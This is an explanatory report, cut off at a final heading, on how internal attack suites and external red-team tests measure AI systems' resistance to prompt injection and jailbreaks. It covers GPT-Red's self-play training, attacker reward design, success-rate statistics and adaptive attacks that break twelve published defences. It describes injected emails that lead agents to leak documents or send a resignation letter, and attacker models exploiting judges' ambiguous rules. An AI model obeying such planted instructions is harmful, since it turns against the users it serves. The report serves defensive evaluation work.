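# Internal attack suites and external red-team tests: what each can show about the security of an AI system

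## What is being compared?

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a plan or a system in order to find its weaknesses before a real enemy does. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The practice passed through Cold War simulations into computer security, and from there into artificial intelligence (AI). Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018, according to its own account, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has invited outsiders to attack its major models since 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

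A developer can test how well its AI system resists attack in two ways. It can build an attack suite, a set of synthetic attacks that it runs against its own system, or it can let people outside the company try to break in. Both methods often produce a percentage, and readers can easily confuse the two, but they support different claims about security.

### An email with an instruction in it

An AI agent is a language model that can act on a user's behalf, for example by opening web pages, reading files and sending messages. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in the company's web browser, gives an everyday example of how this can go wrong. A user asks the agent to summarise the main points of their unread email. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to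 an outside address. The agent has to read that email to summarise it. If it also follows the instructions, the attacker gets the documents without stealing a password or getting the user to click on anything suspicious.

OpenAI found a working attack of this type in its own tests. The user had asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

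Carefully written software keeps commands separate from data, but a language model receives a user's request and a stranger's email as the same kind of text and has to work out which parts to obey. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's rules above the user's requests and both above anything a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an attacker model that OpenAI trained, calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. The protection depends on how reliably the model itself applies the ranking.

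*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines security as protecting an AI system, its infrastructure and its users' data from unauthorised access, theft, manipulation or disruption. This includes keeping adversaries from hijacking the system to cause harm. By this definition, an email assistant should keep serving its user even when a stranger controls part of what it reads.

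### The vocabulary of attack and defence

The hostile email is an indirect prompt injection. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions it should not obey. It is direct when a user types it, for instance to override the rules a shop has given its customer-service bot, and indirect when an attacker places it in content the model reads.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its rules forbid, such as advice on spreading a virus. The user is the attacker and the potential victims are other people, whereas in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. A universal jailbreak is one method that works across many forbidden requests. Safeguards are the layers that block misuse: training that teaches the model to refuse, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and enforcement against accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes deliberate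 misuse as a safety issue and hijacking as a security issue. The distinction matters little for testing, because in both cases an adversary tries to get the system to do something its makers have ruled out. Wallace and colleagues study both kinds of attack with the same attacker model.

Any test of these things needs a threat model, which states who attacks, what they know and control, and what counts as success. Wallace and colleagues use an unusually explicit one for attacks on agents. Their attacker may alter a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unimportant files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. The attacker typically sees the user's latest message and the original text where the attack will be inserted. The attacker can try the attack on the target model a limited number of times, and sometimes sees the full record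 of the model's behavior. Success might mean that simulated private data leaves the system, or that the agent deletes a directory.

The sender of the tax-document email also controls one piece of text, but does not know what the user will ask and never sees the agent's reasoning. A system that withstands an attacker who has this information has passed a harder test in that respect, but it has not been tested against an attacker who can plant text in five places at once.

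An attack success rate can be calculated per test case or per attempt. Wallace and colleagues report the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *GPT‑Red* (2026), averages over single attempts when it compares successive models. In an invented test with 100 cases and 50 attempts at each, suppose that exactly one attempt succeeds in each of 20 cases. The rate per case is 20%, but the rate per attempt is 20 out of 5,000, or 0.4%. The lower figure applies to an attacker who gets one attempt, and the higher figure to an attacker who can keep trying, so a rate is of little use unless its denominator is stated.

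### Who attacks, and where the attacks come from

Ahmad and colleagues treat a red team's position and its methods as separate matters. The team can be inside or outside the company, and its methods can be manual, automated or mixed. People often combine the two, speaking as if insiders test with programs and outsiders test by hand.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, describes a spectrum of independence among testers. First-party testing is done by the developer, second-party testing by someone the developer contracts, and third-party testing by someone with no such tie.

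Companies use these labels more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies "third party" to assessors who sign non-disclosure agreements, are offered payment and submit their publications to OpenAI for approval. By the definition above they are second-party testers or close to it, even though some decline the money and no payment depends on the result. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they report, are also hard to classify. Nobody assigns the participants their work, but the company decides which flaws are in scope and sometimes who may take part. Longpre and colleagues note that Anthropic ran its model safety bounty by invitation only.

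The attacks can come from a fixed list, an attacker model or a person. A fixed list stays the same between runs, which makes versions of a system easy to compare. An attacker model writes new attacks and revises them based on the target's responses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an attack model probes a target model and a judge model assesses the target's responses. A person improvises and changes approach depending on what happens.

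Internal teams use all of these methods. OpenAI keeps fixed benchmarks of indirect prompt injections against browsing and developer tools, and its latest model scored above 97% on them in July 2026. It also trained an attacker model to search for injections that work against its browser agent. Microsoft's red team started with manual testing and adopted automation when the number of products made fully manual testing impractical.

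The best-documented work by contracted testers is manual. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, includes participants from outsourcing firms whose job was to attack other companies' generative AI systems. The nearest example of a contracted tester using a fixed list of tests is the security firm Irregular, an external testing partner of OpenAI. OpenAI describes Irregular as running capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles with a definite solution. These exercises measure how well a model can hack but provide little evidence of how well it resists attack.

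Contractors that train their own attacker models are harder to find, and OpenAI's account of its external testing mentions none. Cost is a plausible reason, since Wallace and colleagues trained their attacker model with computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Ahmad and colleagues point out that contractors with programmatic access to a model can still script their attacks.

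Outsiders with no contract have produced many attacks, both by hand and with automated tools. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of text that worked as jailbreaks on several models. In 2024, Zhan and colleagues published InjecAgent, a fixed set of indirect injections. OpenAI was itself an outsider when it used GPT-Red to attack a vending-machine agent built by another company, Andon Labs, and got the live agent to cut a price and cancel a customer's order. Human experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards meant to keep OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

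| Tester | Fixed list | Attacker model or automated search | Human improvisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First party | OpenAI's injection benchmarks for browsing and developer tools | OpenAI's trained attacker against its browser agent | Microsoft's AI red team in its early years |
| Second party | Irregular's hacking puzzles (these measure capability) | No documented trained attacker; scripted attacks are possible | Outsourcing firms in *Organization Matters* |
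| Third party | InjecAgent | Zou and colleagues' search; GPT-Red against Andon Labs' agent | UK AISI against GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards |

Real tests can combine categories from this grid. The AISI experts discovered a jailbreak themselves, then used a coding agent to build a program that applied it to many forbidden questions. They were an outside team, but the questions came from OpenAI, the developer.

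### What the attacks are aimed at

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish the AI model, the trained core, from the AI system, which adds data inputs, software, hardware and interfaces. A tester may get either one, or something in between. An early snapshot without safeguards shows what the model can do at its worst, but the weaknesses found in it may be gone by release. A later pre-release version may have refusals and classifiers but lack account enforcement. Only the deployed product is complete, and users already have access to it.

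Results for a model do not carry over to the system that contains it, or vice versa. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers target the weakest link, whether it is AI or ordinary software. Components that are safe individually can combine into a vulnerable system, and a secure system can contain insecure components if the controls around them are good enough. In the email case, the model may fall for the hostile instruction, but if the product asks the user to confirm before anything is sent, the documents are not sent unless the user clicks "yes" out of habit. Even if the model ignores the instruction, faulty access controls could let the attacker fetch the files another way.

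Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teaming concentrates on the model and neglects the product around it. Sinha and colleagues present a literature comparison that supports this criticism. In 99 papers on AI red teams, every team exploited an AI component and none reported scanning or attacking the conventional software. In 69 papers on red teams from computer security, no team exploited an AI component. These papers suggest that each community has been testing only the part of the system it specializes in, though published research can lag behind what companies do privately.

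Security is also distinct from dangerous capability. A capability test measures what a model could do for someone it was willing to help, such as whether it could guide a novice through laboratory work with a pathogen. A safeguard test measures whether an attacker can get that help out of the protected product. OpenAI lists these as separate kinds of claim that need different set-ups. The set-ups differ because a refusal in a safeguard test means the defence worked, but in a capability test it hides what the model can do. Developers therefore give some testers a "helpful-only" version that refuses nothing.

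Release decisions can involve both capability tests and attacks on safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those capability tests gave the companies a reason to add safeguards, but someone has to attack the safeguards to find out whether they hold.

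### The question in exact form

A usable test result therefore includes who attacked, where the attacks came from, which version of the model or system they targeted, what threat model and budget applied, and what share of attempts or scenarios succeeded. The question is then which claims about security follow from a result in one cell of the grid.

Suppose a developer runs a fixed list of hostile emails against its assistant and 1% of the attempts succeed. Someone might want to conclude any of the following, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

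1. These emails succeed about 1% of the time against this version of the assistant.
2. New emails from the same source would do about as well.
3. A skilled person with a week to spare would rarely succeed.
4. No attacker whom the threat model allows can reliably get the documents out.

The measurement supports the first claim directly, apart from chance variation. Each of the others also requires an assumption about how well the list represents attacks that nobody has written yet, or about how much a determined human adds. OpenAI similarly says of its own safeguards that a test that leaves out the strongest credible attack may support only a narrower claim about resistance to simpler prompting. Evidence against the fourth claim is much easier to find, because one attack that works reliably within the threat model refutes it, no matter who found the attack or how.

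## How does a developer's own attack suite work?

The 1% in the hostile email example depends on choices the developer made before the test. The developer picked the tasks, wrote the emails or trained a program to write them, chose where in the inbox to put them, and decided what counts as a leak. Another developer could make different choices for equally good reasons and measure 10% on the same assistant.

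### The parts of a suite

Every test in a suite starts from a scenario, which describes the job the assistant is doing when the attack arrives and includes an inbox, a user's request, some tools and something worth stealing. An attacker supplies the hostile text, which goes in at an insertion point, such as the body of one email. A validity check removes attacks that a real stranger could not carry out. A judge then decides from the assistant's actions whether the attack reached its goal, and a scoring rule combines many verdicts into one number.

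The validity check matters because an automated attacker with too much freedom will find ways to succeed that don't expose a real weakness. For example, a stranger can plant text on a web page but cannot change how the agent's search tool works, so an attack that depends on changing the tool is not a useful test of the agent. For GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, Wallace and colleagues use a mix of program code and language models to reject such attacks. The checks may require an attack to match the tool's normal output format or stay under a certain length. Jailbreaks have to pass two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask the model to translate or reword it, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejects attacks that do not resemble a plausible conversation. Wallace and colleagues inspected results and judged the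 checks highly effective, but they give no error rate.

A judge's verdict is hard to dispute when the attack's goal is precise. If the model must never reveal a PIN, for example, a few lines of code can check whether the digits appear in the answer. Vaguer goals need a language model as judge. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues give the judge a written rubric for scoring how close an answer comes to the most harmful answer possible.

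Besides rates per attempt and per case, a suite can score the worst case. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of models released in July, does this for jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. OpenAI expects noisier results with a large attack budget, because both the model and the judge have to get every attempt right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200 and that its errors are independent. In a scenario with 200 attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, so a model that never gave harmful help would appear to fail in most scenarios.

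### From lists of prompts to trained attackers

The simplest attack suite is a fixed list of prompts. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* describes how benchmarks shifted from hand-curated prompts to large automated pipelines between 2022 and 2025.

One reason for the shift is that a suite can no longer show improvement once every new model gets full marks. OpenAI keeps a suite of known injections against connectors, which link its models to services such as email and calendars. It reports scores of 0.649 out of 1 for GPT-5.1, 0.971 for GPT-5.2 and 1.000 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also runs a version with stronger attacks, aimed at web search and at function calling, in which a model uses outside programs. GPT-5.1 scored 0.423 on this version, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the new family, scored 0.910.

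Fixed lists of attacks also make poor training material. Wallace and colleagues point out that a model trained on a limited set of attacks soon overfits, so it resists the patterns it has seen but stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

A language model can write new attacks indefinitely, but early attacker models tended to produce either varied attacks or successful ones. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, measured this trade-off at OpenAI with jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. When they prompted a model to write attacks, the attacks varied widely but only 1% worked. They then trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a numerical reward. The success rate rose to 96%, but the attacks became almost identical, because an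 attacker can keep earning the full reward by repeating one attack that works.

Their remedy had two parts. First, a language model generated a long list of attack goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for the judge. The separate questions are necessary for indirect injections, because no general test for harm covers them. Advice on daily exercise is a good answer for one user and a sign of hijacking for another who asked about train times. Second, the attacker made a series of attempts at each goal and earned a reward that multiplied several terms:

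R = R_success × R_example × R_variety × R_length

R_success is the judge's verdict. R_example measures how close the first attempt in a series stays to a sample attack for that goal. Because the samples differ widely, this keeps the attacks from converging. R_variety applies to the later attempts and equals 1 minus the similarity between the new attempt and the most similar earlier one. Beutel and colleagues compute that similarity after removing the part of the text's numerical representation that encodes the goal, so that the measure reflects tactics more than topic. R_length penalises long attacks because the attacker could easily look original by padding its text with arbitrary words. Since the terms are multiplied, a successful attack that copies an earlier one receives almost no reward.

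The full method succeeded in 79% of attempts. It scored 0.48 on a measure of stylistic variety where 0 means identical attacks, compared with 0.05 for plain reinforcement learning and 0.67 for the untrained attacker. It succeeded 35% of the time on indirect injections, compared with 2% without training. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the runs differed a good deal.

By December 2025, OpenAI had an automated attacker that could test a draft injection against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas before committing to it. A simulator ran the agent on the draft and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI hides that reasoning from outside users and relies on this access to keep its own attacker ahead of real ones. The attacker led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, using strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's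 human red teaming or in outside reports.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach to many more kinds of task. Under its threat model, the attacker can alter one tool response or a few unimportant files. Most of the scenarios are adapted from tasks that OpenAI already uses to train ordinary abilities. The training program pauses a task just before the model reads something from outside, and lets the attacker edit a designated part of that material. A developer with many realistic tasks can turn them into many realistic attack scenarios this way. Wallace and colleagues built scenarios for web browsing, email and calendars, function calls, coding, and images such as screenshots and scanned documents.

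OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, which means that the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time, by competing. One round goes as follows:

1. The training program draws a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one defender model.
2. It chooses an insertion point and a goal that suits it, such as sending a secret key to an outside address. It also gives the attacker the information that the threat model allows.
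3. The attacker writes drafts and tries them on the defender, using a tool that runs the defender and reports what happened. When it is satisfied, or time runs out, it submits one final attack. The drafts do not count.
4. Automatic checks examine the final attack. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
6. Judges calculate the rewards for both sides.
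7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In the indirect scenarios, the attacker earns its reward by reaching the goal with a valid attack. The defender must both ignore the attack and finish the user's task, so it can miss its reward even when the attack fails. If resistance alone earned the reward, an email assistant could get a perfect score by refusing to read email. In the direct scenarios, a program can usually check whether the developer's rule was followed, and the attacker's gain is often exactly the defender's loss.

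The rehearsal in step 3 measurably improves the attacks. Wallace and colleagues took an attacker that had finished training and gave it a fixed number of queries to a defender. It could use them for independent attempts or to revise its attacks after seeing each result. Revision broke more test cases for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as that number increased.

They also compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a prompted model, a prompted model that could rehearse, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defenders that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and were the most robust on held-out tests. During the run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a new strategy and fell once the defender learned to resist it. Its attacks progressed from simple attempts to override the rules to more elaborate deceptions. These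 comparisons used direct injections and a smaller GPT-5 series model as the defender, so they are more useful as evidence for the method in general than as an explanation of any particular GPT-5.6 score.

### Why one defender was not enough

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The same problem had arisen in the 2024 experiments, where Beutel and colleagues addressed it by rewarding variety directly. GPT-Red's designers instead trained the attacker against many defenders, including models that were highly robust to different types of attack. An attack that beats one defender may fail against another, so the attacker does better if it probes each defender for its particular weakness.

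To see whether this happened, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine defenders that were not learning. They then tried the attacks that had succeeded against one defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to particular defenders rather than finding a single trick that worked on all of them. In a separate experiment, an attacker trained against a fixed defender became good mainly at beating that defender.

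The evidence is suggestive but thinner than the evidence from 2024. Wallace and colleagues describe the single-defender runs as preliminary, and they judge the variety of GPT-Red's attacks largely by reading them. The 2024 measurements of variety also had limits. One competing method's attacks scored as varied, but Beutel and colleagues found them fairly uniform when they read them.

### What GPT-5.6 scored

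OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write injections for training GPT-5.6. Several tests followed, and their results differ widely. Wallace and colleagues report most of them. The exact rates for indirect injections come from a table that OpenAI added to its system card on 3 August, as reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Terra and Luna are the family's cheaper models.

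| Test | What training had left out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | The test environments | 0.05% of attempts succeed against Sol |
| GPT-Red in a copy of an outside challenge | The challenge's scenarios and goals | 3.77% of attempts succeed against Sol, 3.32% against Terra, 2.94% against Luna |
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | The strongest attacks, one dataset per domain, all agentic coding | The defender succeeds between just over 50% and 89% of the time |
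| Human-written attacks from the outside challenge | The attacks, which people wrote | No attack succeeds, after correction of one grading error |

The 0.05% rate is equivalent to one success in 2,000 attempts. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red defines the rate as an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in held-out environments. The environments were new, but GPT-5.6 had been trained using GPT-Red's work.

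The outside challenge was a public competition in 2025 in which people attacked agents by indirect injection. OpenAI rebuilt it internally and ran GPT-Red on the scenarios, letting it query each model and revise its attacks. The attack success rate in this test is also an average over attempts, and it is about 75 times as high as the direct rate for Sol. Both the kind of attack and the scenarios changed between the two tests, so the gap can't be attributed to either change alone. OpenAI tested the models without the other protections used in a product, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to do worse.

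For the range from 50% to 89%, OpenAI held material back in three ways. It first ran each of a set of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked them by how often they worked. It then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. A random split would have made both halves equally strong, and a good score might have meant only that the model recognised familiar material. The ranked split shows whether resistance extends to stronger attacks than those in training, but not whether it extends to attacks from another source, because GPT-Red wrote both halves.

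The other two splits concern the task. OpenAI withheld one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search or function calling, and kept the whole domain of agentic coding out of GPT-5.6's robustness training. A model that had only learned to distrust odd text in search results would do badly when the same kind of text appeared in a code file. GPT-5.6 succeeded more than half the time on all of these tests, so some of its resistance carried over, but on the test where it did worst it still failed in nearly half of the cases.

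Neither end of the range is an estimate of how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, since OpenAI had picked some of these attacks for how well they worked. Wallace and colleagues also warn that ambiguous cases and grading noise sometimes keep any model from reaching 100%. They do not say how many of the missing points come from these problems.

GPT-5.6 had an advantage in every test where GPT-Red was the attacker, because OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red could adjust to GPT-5.6 by querying it during a test, but had not trained against it for thousands of rounds. A successor that had might well find more attacks that work.

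### What a suite does well

According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, human red teaming finds working attacks, but too few to train a model on. An attacker model such as GPT-Red can generate as many as the developer's computing power allows. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injections that imitate the target model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.1 withstood only 5.2% of the attacks in OpenAI's test of this class. GPT-5.6, which was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, withstood 95.9%. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before and around the release of GPT-5.6.

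A developer can also rerun its suite whenever the system changes, to check that nothing that worked before has broken. Software engineers call this regression testing. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced the models that most people use in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the company ran its known injections against the new versions and found them on a par with their predecessors. Even a suite on which every model gets full marks is useful here. If a connector score fell from 1.000 to 0.95 after an update, the developer would know that something had gone wrong and could examine the cases that failed.

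Comparisons between versions work only if the rest of the test stays the same. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. The amount of reasoning can also differ. The August safety tests used the models' lowest reasoning settings, while Wallace and colleagues tested at roughly high reasoning. Rates also vary between sessions, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* recommends repeated runs to get a usable benchmark.

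OpenAI's comparisons are also complicated by the use of earlier versions of GPT-Red to supply training attacks for previous models. This began with GPT-5.2 according to the GPT-Red paper by Wallace and colleagues, and with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The steady fall in attack success since then therefore reflects several rounds of this training, along with everything else that changed between models.

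Attacks can also succeed less often because the model has become less useful, either by refusing more or by being able to do less. Alongside the attacks, OpenAI tested for general ability and needless refusal, and it reports that ordinary capabilities were unaffected.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used an attack suite to separate the effect of the model from that of the safeguards around it. Its internal attacker targets Claude in a web browser and gets 100 attempts in each environment, adapting between attempts. Anthropic reports successes as a share of the attacks that Claude encountered, so an attack on a page that Claude never opened is presumably not counted.

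| Model | Model alone | Earlier safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 without safeguards cuts the rate from 13.8% to 8.0%, while keeping Sonnet 4.5 and adding the improved safeguards cuts it to 1.9%. This comparison helps a team decide what to work on next. Each cell of the table took between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts. Human attackers could hardly repeat the same effort twelve times, because they would tire or become more skilled along the way.

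### Where the developer's assumptions enter

The choice of scenario can greatly change a result. VentureBeat summarises Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and still 57.1% with them. A developer that tested only the coding environment would have accurately reported a success rate of zero.

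The same caution applies to the better results that followed. Anthropic reports its largest gains for Claude Opus 5 over Opus 4.8 in resistance to injections, across coding, computer use and browser use. The success rate of browser attacks was zero across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is strong evidence, but only about those scenarios.

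An attack suite works from a list of goals. GPT-Red's training goals for indirect attacks include leaking simulated private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. If nobody thinks to list a goal, such as making an agent waste its owner's money on pointless computation, the attacker gets no reward for achieving it and the judge doesn't check for it.

The insertion point also limits GPT-Red, which cannot plant two emails that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, even within its threat model, GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns, and jailbreaks.

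The judge is perhaps the hardest part to get right, because a trained attacker learns to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the defender's. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguous rules. Sometimes a reasonable answer broke the letter of an instruction, and the grading code counted it as a successful attack. For the results added in August, OpenAI revised the grading to remove ambiguity and make the judge harder to fool.

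In the 2024 experiments, the measured success rate depended heavily on this choice. Beutel and colleagues rewarded their jailbreak attacker for satisfying two judges: a general classifier of unsafe content and the question written for each goal. The attackers that made a series of attempts succeeded 79% to 86% of the time according to the classifier, depending on how the researchers rewarded variety, but only 3% of the time according to the goal-specific questions. They had learned to produce unsafe content of some kind, but it rarely met the goals the researchers had set.

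## What does a low attack success rate prove?

GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 0.05% of attempts. Whether that is low enough depends first on how many attempts an attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.0005 per attempt, a single attempt almost always fails, but the chance of at least one success is 39% over 1,000 attempts and 92% over 5,000. For the indirect injections, which succeed 3.77% of the time, that chance is about 50% after 18 attempts and 98% after 100. The Decoder similarly concluded from OpenAI's figures that a sizable number of attacks get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

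### One attempt or many

Counting successes per request instead of per attempt can make an attack look more effective than it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier study that reported a success rate of 89% of forbidden requests for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The first method drew 392 answers to each request and counted as successful if at least one was harmful. The other drew only one answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two figures measure different things.

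Chouldechova and colleagues also put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 50 times each with its randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier comparison had scored 88%, though with a different judge. Most of the success credited to clever jailbreaks may therefore have come from repeated attempts.

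The formula also requires every scenario to be equally easy to break, but suite results often include only an average success rate. Suppose the average is 0.05%. If every scenario has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being broken on each attempt, 1,000 attempts at each would break about 39% of the scenarios. If instead one scenario in 2,000 is broken on every attempt and the rest never are, 1,000 attempts at each would break no more scenarios than a single attempt would. For independent attempts, the formula therefore gives the largest share of scenarios that would be broken at a given average success rate.

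Measured rates do fall below the formula's prediction. Single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in graphical-interface scenarios succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every scenario had those same odds, 98% would have been broken within 20 attempts, but the measured rate without safeguards was 78.6% even after 200. The gap is smaller for the newer Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 on a benchmark of indirect injections, where the formula predicts about 3% within 15.

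This unevenness only partly helps the developer, because an attacker who can choose the scenario will choose one where the system is weak. Attempts are also not independent when the attacker learns from each failure, and the formula can then underestimate the danger.

### When every attack fails

If a developer runs 3,000 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

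At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, the developer would need to run about 58,000 test attacks without a success.

The rule also depends on what counts as a separate trial. In browser use, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios that the same attack procedure would break. If the 3,000 invented attacks were 100 attempts in each of 30 scenarios, they would provide a good deal of evidence about those 30, but for scenarios in general, n would be closer to 30 and the bound closer to 10%.

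All this arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the real attacker's attempts, and that the judge scores them correctly. A larger n does not correct for a false assumption. The second assumption is the weakest, since a real attacker has no reason to draw from the developer's distribution.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested what happens when that assumption fails. A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using methods that revised their attempts in response to each defence. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had used either static attacks or automated attacks with little computing power that nobody had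 adapted to the defence.

| How the defence works | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | About 95% or more for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
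| A check whose details the attacker does not know | MELON, Data Sentinel | 76% for MELON, or 95% if the attacker knows the design; every test case for Data Sentinel |

The rates in the table are shares of test cases, not of single attempts. MetaSecAlign's reported rate had been 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while an attacker plants text in the output of its tools. The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

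The contrast is clearest for GPT-5 Mini, a small model. AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded against it, with or without an added defence. If that attack had been run on 80 scenarios, the number Nasr and colleagues used for their adaptive attack, the rule of three would put its success rate below 4%. That bound applies only to the static attack. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios when the model had no added defence, and in between 47% and 81% when it had one.

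Part of that jump comes from letting the adaptive attack query the system up to 800 times per scenario. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a determined attacker can succeed, and the attacker's best result in each scenario is the right measure for that question. It would be an unfair way to rank two attack methods by the standard of Chouldechova and colleagues. When the attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, it typically needed far fewer than 800 queries, with a median between 38 and 110 depending on the defence.

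Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attacked, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, one did better than the search, succeeding in 75%, and two did worse.

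The competition also shows how much the success rate per submission can differ from the rate per challenge. Against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded, yet Nasr and colleagues write that participants defeated every challenge. (A few challenges have a listed rate of 0.0%, which rounding could explain if there were thousands of submissions.) The rate per submission also depends on who takes part. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3% without it. Differences in who submitted and in what they had already learned are a more plausible explanation than the filter itself, which is unlikely to have made the model that much weaker.

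These failures support only limited conclusions. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score. They left out systems that lock the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Such systems are an exception to the general pattern, though they suit only some tasks. Nasr and colleagues also acknowledge that filters stop unsophisticated attackers. But filters can make an agent much less useful. With PIGuard, the most resistant filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for useful work fell from 74% to 39%.

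### Have newer defences done better?

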